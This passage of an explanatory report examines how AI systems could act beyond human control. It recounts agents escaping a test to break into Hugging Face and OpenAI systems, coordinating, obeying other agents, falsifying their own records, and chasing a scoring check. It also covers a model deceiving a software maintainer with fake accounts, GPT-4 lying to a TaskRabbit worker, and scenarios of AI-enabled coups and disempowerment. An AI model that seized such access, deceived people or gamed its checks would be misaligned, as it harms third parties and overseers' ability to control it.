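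Qu and colleagues think an agent could overcome this by copying itself across many hosts. The group would persist as long as it started new copies faster than people shut them down. But each copy must pay for its own server, so the translation agent, which has $3,000 and loses money every day, couldn't do this for long.

Developers also have a reason to keep the key, because they want the profit. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. Someone might still release a fully detached agent as an experiment, but there is no public evidence of one that has supported itself for long on its earnings. An agent that took computing power without permission wouldn't have to earn anything and could keep running until somebody noticed.

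## AI agents that took access they were not given: the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Luna and Utah's AI prescriber, which use only what people gave them, these agents took access that nobody had given them.

Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) along with a longer technical report. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report,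 and there was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it.

### How the agents came to work together

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of practice software through a particular flaw and bring back hidden data, called the "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. To measure their full ability, it left out many of the safeguards in the models its customers use. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

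Some of the tasks may be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note asking for help on a shared internal service. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

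Some agents began directing others. One with an unusually large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Nobody at OpenAI had put any agent in charge of the others, but some had a kind of command because other agents obeyed them.

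### What the agents seemed to want

The models write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators some evidence of what they were trying to do. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting the flags, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained them. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to make that check. The agents therefore spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues there about the scoring.

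METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, including about 60 for whom it was the main motive. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives overlap, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. But METR and OpenAI both connect the attack to the test the agents had been given. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

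Of the same 100 agents, 66 also showed an interest in shared computers or login credentials that went beyond their own tasks, and 21 wanted to help other agents. This fits Carlsmith's argument that extra access is useful for many goals. The argument also implies that agents will try to keep running, which fits their behavior less well. Agents recruited volunteers for risky experiments from among those running out of budget. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the rest, which an agent that wanted above all to keep running would have refused to do.

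Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the plan manipulative. METR found no agent that tried to tell a person what was happening.

### What the agents gained and how they lost it

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that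 the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

The agents also gained access to OpenAI's own systems, both before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

| What the agents reached | When they had it | How they lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator control of the service they used for messages | 26 June to 5 July, and again from 13 July | OpenAI took the service offline, and later cut the agents off again |
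| Hugging Face's internal systems | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face revoked the credentials and shut the agents out |
| Administrator control of a group of OpenAI research computers | 19 July | OpenAI closed the route the next day and began rebuilding the system |

The attack on Hugging Face had largely died down before the company ended it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, some noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait. Others had gone back to attacking OpenAI. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents changed evaluation settings on 19 July and retrieved the private code OpenAI used to score them.

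Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and nobody at OpenAI had yet connected its agents with the attack. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

People could therefore take back everything the agents had gained, but only once they knew about it. In early July, OpenAI accidentally erased an earlier message board, which had appeared in May, while repairing the damaged service. The leaders handling the repair didn't realise what the board was for, and agents built a new one within two days of the restart.

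Hugging Face and METR both needed AI to find out what had happened. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through, and the commercial models it tried first refused to help because the material looked like an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. METR's analysis used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. Some of the evidence was unreliable because at least 96 agents had put false entries in the records of their own actions. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. An agent that got better at falsifying its records could make revocation much slower.

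Stopping the agents caused serious but manageable disruption. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. Unlike the hospitals that relied on their purchasing agent, neither company depended on the agents it was shutting out.

### The UK institute's test

Later the same month, a model from a different company acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with safeguards against hacking turned off. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the task, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according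 to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model had found a way to reach the project but still needed a person's approval, which it tried to get by deception.

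In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This weakens the excuse that the model thought the project and its maintainer were part of the exercise. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. It could evidently recognise the harm, but this didn't reliably affect what it did during a task.

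Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The excuse is more convincing for four other incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. In each, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Attacking a real company under those instructions is still dangerous, but it gives less reason to think that the model would knowingly attack one.

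### The sceptical premises after the break-in

The two cases are strong evidence that AI systems can misbehave like this without researchers writing contrived prompts to provoke them. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or deceive a maintainer, and the targets were real. The cases also limit Mueller's claim about deployed systems, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

A sceptic can reply that these were still laboratory conditions. Both tests required hacking and ran with safeguards off, and ExploitGym gave the agents tasks they probably couldn't do. OpenAI found that its standard customer set-up could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. That reduction is less reassuring for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

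The reply is also weaker for the incidents during training, because some of those tasks had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked documents, and it tried to break through the limits on its internet access. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a website that offered no way to set one. It took full control of its computer to change the time, and according to OpenAI the training process rewarded it for succeeding. Training can therefore teach a model to take access even when its developer doesn't want it to.

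The break-in shows that AI systems are not always limited to the means people give them. OpenAI had given the agents little more than practice computers and a way to install software. The break-in is weaker evidence that AI systems have aims of their own, because nearly everything the agents did can be traced to trying to pass a test. But a lack of such aims offers little protection, since Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines whatever the agents' motives were.

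Neither case involved independent control. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI and the institute could switch off, and they owned nothing. The organisations testing them paid for their computing, which a self-supporting agent would have to pay for from its own earnings.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI companies' internal agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to stop it. METR expected more robust operations to become much more plausible within months. The July break-in was large, but it fits the second part of that conclusion, since the agents lost most of what they had within about a day of OpenAI starting to investigate. It also shows how much stopping such an operation depends on someone starting an investigation. METR's August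 investigation didn't revise the estimate, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The agents themselves couldn't be defendants, because they have no legal personality and no money to pay a penalty.

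If California's law AB 316 applies to this suit, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI has described the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also points out that the agents used previously unknown software flaws.

The company's account also contains evidence for the other side. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the internal service in this way, and they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the version in use by late August would have alerted its security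 team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July version might not have done so, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI can answer that the leaders who dealt with the damaged service in early July didn't understand why the message board mattered. That will help only if the court thinks they had no reason to find out, and by early July other people at the company had known about the messages for more than a month.

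## Physical action: driverless cars, robots, hired people and the supply chain

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face moved only data, but a driverless taxi's software steers a car weighing about two tonnes past pedestrians with nobody in the driver's seat. Mueller's objection that AI systems lack effectors, the means to act physically, doesn't apply to the taxi, because a company built the car and connected the software to it. Robots with hands are much less reliable, and where they fail, an AI system can sometimes pay a person to do the task. All of these systems depend on electricity, chips and metal that people supply.

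### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the leading driverless taxi operator in the United States. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026)). Its public service reached 14 cities that month (Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026)). Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter without a human driver (El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026)).

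Many times a second, the car's software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. It predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go, picks a path and sets the steering, brakes and motor. If it can't interpret a scene, such as a road that may be closed, it can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo says these workers answer questions or suggest a path but don't steer, and that the car can reject a suggestion. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which is far too few to be driving them.

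Regulators decide whether driverless cars may operate. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and within days the company had stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis the following year. People could halt the fleet whatever the software did, and passengers could take other taxis. California's emergency services can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

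But a sudden stop can also cause trouble. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. So many requests came in that the answers were late, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

Traffic law took time to adapt to driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because a ticket had to name a driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can instead send the company a notice of the violation.

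A driverless taxi has a lot of discretion over the next few seconds of driving but almost none over anything else, and it can't choose its customers or its city. People supervise its driving less than they might seem to, though. Nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drive in California carry no passenger, so nobody is aboard to press the button asking the car to pull over. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports that Waymo wants to expand its fleet from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by that date. Suspending a fleet of that size would be more disruptive than suspending today's, but a city that still had buses and human drivers could manage without it.

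### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Unlike a driverless car, which mostly has to avoid touching anything, a household robot has to handle objects all day, many of which bend, slip or break.

Many robots divide the work between two AI models. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls them the orchestrator and the executor. The orchestrator is a language model that breaks "clear the table" into steps such as "pick up the cup". The executor is usually a vision-language-action model, trained on recorded robot movements to turn camera images and a short instruction into gripper positions or joint angles. Other software converts these into motor commands.

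In 2026 researchers increasingly left out the executor and let a general language model control the robot directly. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested this on a real robot with two arms:

1. The model receives the task, the positions of the arms and pictures from three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist.
2. It outputs seven numbers for each arm. Three give the gripper's position, three its orientation and one how far it should open.
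3. A program works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there. It cuts back any movement that is too large or beyond the arm's limits.
4. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model chooses its next action. It has 40 actions to finish the task.

Reasoning about the task was rarely the main difficulty. When stacking bowls, for example, every model worked out that the bowls were too wide for the gripper and had to be pinched by the rim. But the rims were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether the gripper held a bowl or nothing. The better models lifted the bowl to check, while the weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted actions trying to pick up bowls they were already holding.

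Real arms also sag under their own weight, and cameras show the same object from slightly different angles. Small errors like these add up. If a chore takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only 36% of attempts. Software can often undo an error, but a robot can't undo knocking a glass off the table. One of Google's models also reasoned so slowly that the robot's motors sometimes overheated from holding the arms up, which ended the trial.

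A lack of training data is another reason movement lags behind reasoning. Language models learned from the large amount of text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of recorded movements for robots.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic has tested how far its Claude models can help people program robots, and how far they can do it alone. In August 2025 it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Claude Opus 4.1, the best model available to that team, couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

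Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and ran three trials. The model could now do the four tasks that both human teams had finished, and it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

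The robot dog still didn't fetch the ball. It got behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had managed to fetch it after some practice. The experiment is good evidence that AI can now set up an unfamiliar machine quickly, but the manufacturer had already solved the harder problem of making the dog walk.

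In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and other bodies. According to Leet and colleagues, the models were more reliable when they wrote or trained a program to control the robot than when they issued each low-level command themselves.

### Language models in charge of robots

In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs tested whether language models could direct a small wheeled robot in tasks based on the request to "pass the butter". The robot had to find a package, work out which bag held the butter, and wait for the person to take it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people operating the same robot remotely completed 95%. When the person moved, no model noticed and asked where they were. Andon Labs also wrote that the robot repeatedly drove off the stairs, although it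 could solve mathematics problems that nobody at the company could.

That result is now mostly out of date. Leet and colleagues tested nine models from July to October 2026 on six tasks, such as putting a cap on a pen, with 20 trials per task. The best average scores were 45% to 48%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Full completion was fairly rare, but the record score had been doubling about every 54 days. This trend can't continue for long, since a score of 48% can only double once. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the trials from video.

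The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks using real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts in November, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report. It tied a knot, and it also spread out a T-shirt, a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in models controlling a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano or add numbers on an abacus. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model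 left any laundry in the washing machine.

Scores in robot tests depend heavily on the tasks and on the software around the model. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), leading models failed all the main test tasks, and the best completed 32% of an easier set. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system called AMP1 that used Claude Opus 5.5 and succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve real tasks. The best specialised model in the comparison succeeded in 49, though only AMP1 could recover from robot errors. Without this advantage, AMP1 still succeeded in 94.

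Speed and cost limit practical use more than these percentages suggest. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, taking about 30 minutes and $115 for each success. A person paid $20 an hour would cost $10 for the same half-hour. Playground projects that if the pace of improvement since September lasted another year, the model would complete nine in ten at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Although the faster forecast projects a year of progress from only three months, it no longer seems absurd.

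### Robots in factories, laboratories and homes

Factories suit robots better than homes do because the same part arrives in the same place all day. Figure, a Californian company, reported that its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during an 11-month trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina in 2025. The robots ran for about 1,250 hours in total, and Figure then retired the model. BMW later announced a trial of another company's humanoid at its Leipzig factory for 2026. These trials involve few robots compared with the millions of ordinary industrial robots, which mostly repeat movements an engineer has programmed.

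An AI system may not need a humanoid robot to act physically if the equipment around it already accepts commands. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way to connect AI to laboratory and factory machines. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, describes microscopes that could search for a particular molecule at all hours, unattended. Such a standard could extend AI's physical reach faster than better robotic hands would, because laboratories already own the machines. Each laboratory would still have to connect its own equipment, and could disconnect it.

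Homes are harder for robots to work in. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores that NEO hasn't learned, the owner can arrange for a 1X employee to operate it remotely. A video of a robot folding towels is therefore poor evidence of what its AI can do, because a person may be controlling it.

Text-only safety tests can also mislead. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they described what they would do, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, largely because models often misunderstood their surroundings. Another model denied entering a private office in 62 of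 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real rates would be lower.

People can still stop these robots easily. Leet and colleagues describe a team that stopped its tests on a real robot after 33 recorded trials because GPT-6 Astra kept ordering unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. A robot in a home or factory also needs somebody to charge it, repair it and pay for the model that runs it. The danger is that it might injure somebody before anyone can switch it off, which is more a problem of safety than of independent control.

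### Hiring people to act

Andon Labs' founders said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that an AI system needs either robots or hired humans to act in the real world. Hired humans are much more dexterous. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, couldn't move when passengers left doors open, so the company paid DoorDash delivery drivers to close them in an Atlanta trial it confirmed in early 2026. One driver was offered $6.25, plus $5 once the door was shut.

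In an early example from 2023, during a safety test before GPT-4's release, the model messaged a worker on the errand service TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers helped the model use the site, so the test is better evidence that it could deceive people than that it could hire them on its own.

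RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent can search the profiles, offer a job and pay for it through software. The site soon claimed hundreds of thousands of registered workers, but registrations reflect curiosity about the site rather than how much work is done through it. When Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered his services, he earned nothing in two days, and the jobs he found were mostly publicity for AI companies.

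*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta, 2026) examined 303 jobs posted on the site. Ninety-nine of them, about a third, came through the channels for software, but a person can use the same channels with an ordinary script, so these jobs aren't proof of an agent acting by itself. Some of the jobs looked abusive, such as impersonating someone or getting past an identity check, and the median price was $25 per worker. The study didn't measure how many people accepted the offers, but it shows that the site wasn't screening out jobs that a few simple rules would have caught.

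Workers can turn down the job, ask what it is for, take the money and do nothing, or call the police. Luna's clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores its instructions, even though he has a steady job to lose. Someone doing one errand for $25 has less reason to obey. The agent also can't easily check the work, since a photograph of a delivered parcel may be fake. If the agent's owner freezes its account, it can't pay workers and they stop helping.

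But hired people can refuse to help with a harmful plan only if they know what they are taking part in. One person might buy a container, another might rent a garage and a third might drive a parcel across town, and none of them would have reason to object. Criminals already split up work in this way. Firms that see all the payments are better placed than any one courier to notice such a plan. An agent that needed hundreds of errands would also leave many witnesses and have to keep paying the people who ran them.

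### Whether AI could keep its own hardware running

An AI system can direct cars, robots and hired people only while the computers it runs on keep working, and large computing centres need frequent attention. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, mostly from faulty hardware. Software handled most recoveries automatically, but it couldn't replace broken chips.

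The table gives rough guesses at how soon AI systems would be in trouble if people stopped doing each kind of work.

| What AI systems need | What people do now | When the lack of people would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, deliver fuel and repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Working data centres | Replace failed chips, cables and cooling pumps | Days for the largest jobs, months for smaller ones |
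| New chips | Run chip factories and build their machines | Years, as the existing chips wear out |
| Metals and minerals | Mine, refine and transport them | Years, with stockpiles and scrap |

Chips are probably the hardest of these to make without people. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has roughly 100,000 parts. Chip manufacturers also need high-purity quartz to melt silicon, and much of the world's supply comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. A hurricane stopped production there in September 2024.

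Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has written about self-sufficient AI as a separate milestone. AI systems would reach it when they could maintain and expand their own hardware even if every human disappeared. This is a much higher standard than doing office work as well as people, because AI systems would also have to do the work of every miner, electrician and machine repairer in the supply chain. It is also easier to define than "general intelligence", because it depends on whether the systems would keep running without people.

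Until AI systems reach that point, a system that destroyed humanity would soon destroy itself too. That is some reassurance about extinction, provided the system plans far enough ahead to take this into account. It is much less reassurance about an AI taking control, because people could keep running the mines and power stations under its direction.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, describe how AI might become physically self-sufficient. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories run by AI build more robots and factories. They estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking.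 Finally, very small machines might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

Even the second estimate, doubling every year, would turn 10,000 robots into about 10 million in ten years. It depends on two large assumptions: that AI can do all the mental work in industry and that robots can do all the physical work. The robots that couldn't load a dishwasher in November are a long way from maintaining a chip factory. But the estimate covers growth once those problems were solved, so current failures are better evidence of when that growth would start than of how fast it would be.

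A stronger objection is that some industrial processes take time however many workers are available. An advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, partly because companies need permits and must deal with people who live nearby. Robots could dig faster, but regulators would still need time to decide. Davidson and Hadshar's scenario therefore also depends on owners, investors and governments wanting rapid growth and allowing it. Military and commercial competition could make them want it, but could also lead a government to cut off another country's supplies.

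### A robot that can replace itself

Suppose a robot takes 5,000 robot-hours to build, counting the work of mining the metal, making the parts and assembling them. It works for 18,000 hours before it wears out, which is more than 14 times the running time Figure reported at BMW. If it did nothing but build robots, it could produce

18,000 / 5,000 = 3.6

new ones. To replace itself, it would have to spend only about 28% of its working life on construction. The rest would be free for running power stations and repairing computers. At 6,000 hours a year, it would last three years and could build its successor in ten months, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for the whole system.

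Now suppose each robot needs a controller chip that only a factory with human staff can make. The factory stops supplying chips when there are 10,000 robots and 2,000 spare chips. The robots have enough labour to build 36,000 successors but enough chips for only 2,000. Once the original robots and their successors wear out, none are left. Even a part that costs little can stop production if it is missing. In 2021 carmakers halted assembly lines for lack of chips that cost a few dollars.

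Recycling would slow the decline. If the robots could reuse the chips from 80% of worn-out machines, and had no spares, their number would fall by a fifth every three years. About a tenth would still be working after 30 years.

The robots might also find another way to make chips. Each has 13,000 hours to spare after replacing itself, so if they had no other work to do, they could use an extremely wasteful method and still maintain their numbers. People would keep their hold over the robots only if making chips required something extra labour couldn't provide, such as secret know-how or a machine the robots couldn't copy. The people with the chip factory would also have to be willing to stop selling, and they might never do so if the robots' operator were their best customer.

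## How authority could pass to AI without anyone deciding it

A chip factory may never stop supplying a fleet of robots, even if it could, when the robots' operator is its best customer. People could lose control of AI elsewhere in the same way, by keeping the legal right to withdraw a system's authority while using that right would do them more and more harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to whole societies, with people permanently losing their influence over the economy, the state and culture even though no AI system sets out to take it.

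### Why institutions need people

Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though less visibly, that institutions can't run without human work. Companies have to pay their workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too far. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they might refuse an order to shoot.

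Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. An AI that could do almost any mental task more cheaply than people would leave them much less other work to move to.

| System | What it needs from people now | What people could lose if AI supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, which pays for most of what people buy | Wages, and with them much of their say over what companies produce |
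| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | The power to refuse orders or withhold cooperation |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | A limit on harmful ideas, which now tend to die out if they ruin the people who hold them |

Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other governments, especially in war. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so after a few years fewer people could do the work if the AI had to stop.

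Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from the economy, or relying on voters to restrain the state, can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax.

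The closest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive a windfall, although Norwegians, unlike people in the full scenario, still work and pay taxes.

### When a few people gain the power

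In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the same loss of leverage but expect a small group of people to benefit. Seizing a country has always required many soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. A leader with enough AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person even when doing so is illegal. Someone could secretly design a model to serve a particular person or group, and armies and ministries could later adopt it. Or a few people at a leading AI company could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

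After such a coup, the AI systems would still have only delegated authority, because the leader could withdraw it, but everyone else would have lost that ability. To guard against a coup, auditors could look for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and companies could share access to their best systems with several outside bodies. Neither measure would do much about gradual disempowerment, in which every system may be working exactly as its buyer intended.

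### Owners, officials and loyal AI

Davidson finds gradual disempowerment much less convincing than a coup. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, he argues that the plausible versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

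Davidson's economic objection is that people would still own the AI systems. If the systems can't own property, the income from their work goes to their owners, and if they could earn wages, governments could tax those wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so this is better evidence that wealth can move between people than that it can pass to machines. Davidson accepts that his objection offers little reassurance to people without capital.

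He also doubts that presidents and company heads could lose power while keeping their offices. Defenders of the argument reply that an office can become ceremonial. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for instance, but the king doesn't set the rates. A minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts could end up in a similar position. One weakness of the comparison is that English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

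Davidson adds that truthful AI systems would warn leaders that they were losing control. But that depends on whose interests the systems serve. An AI system bought by a finance ministry may faithfully pursue the ministry's targets even if this reduces the influence of the minister or the public. A company might also believe the warning and still be unable to slow down without losing customers. Davidson answers that only a few governments and leading companies would need to agree, and that they deal with each other often enough to punish cheating. That is plausible for the companies that build the most advanced models, but much less so for the thousands of firms that decide how many human buyers or auditors to keep.

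Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would give people more time to respond. Davidson thinks people could deal with many of the problems as they appear, with help from AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back, such as organised opposition and political conflict. The mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social upheaval before the technology arrived.

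The possibility of public opposition is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, but they discuss protest mainly to argue that a state with automated surveillance and police could suppress it. Opposition might come earlier, while the state still needed human police. The main uncertainty is whether losses that come one job or one approval at a time would provoke enough opposition.

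### How much people already delegate

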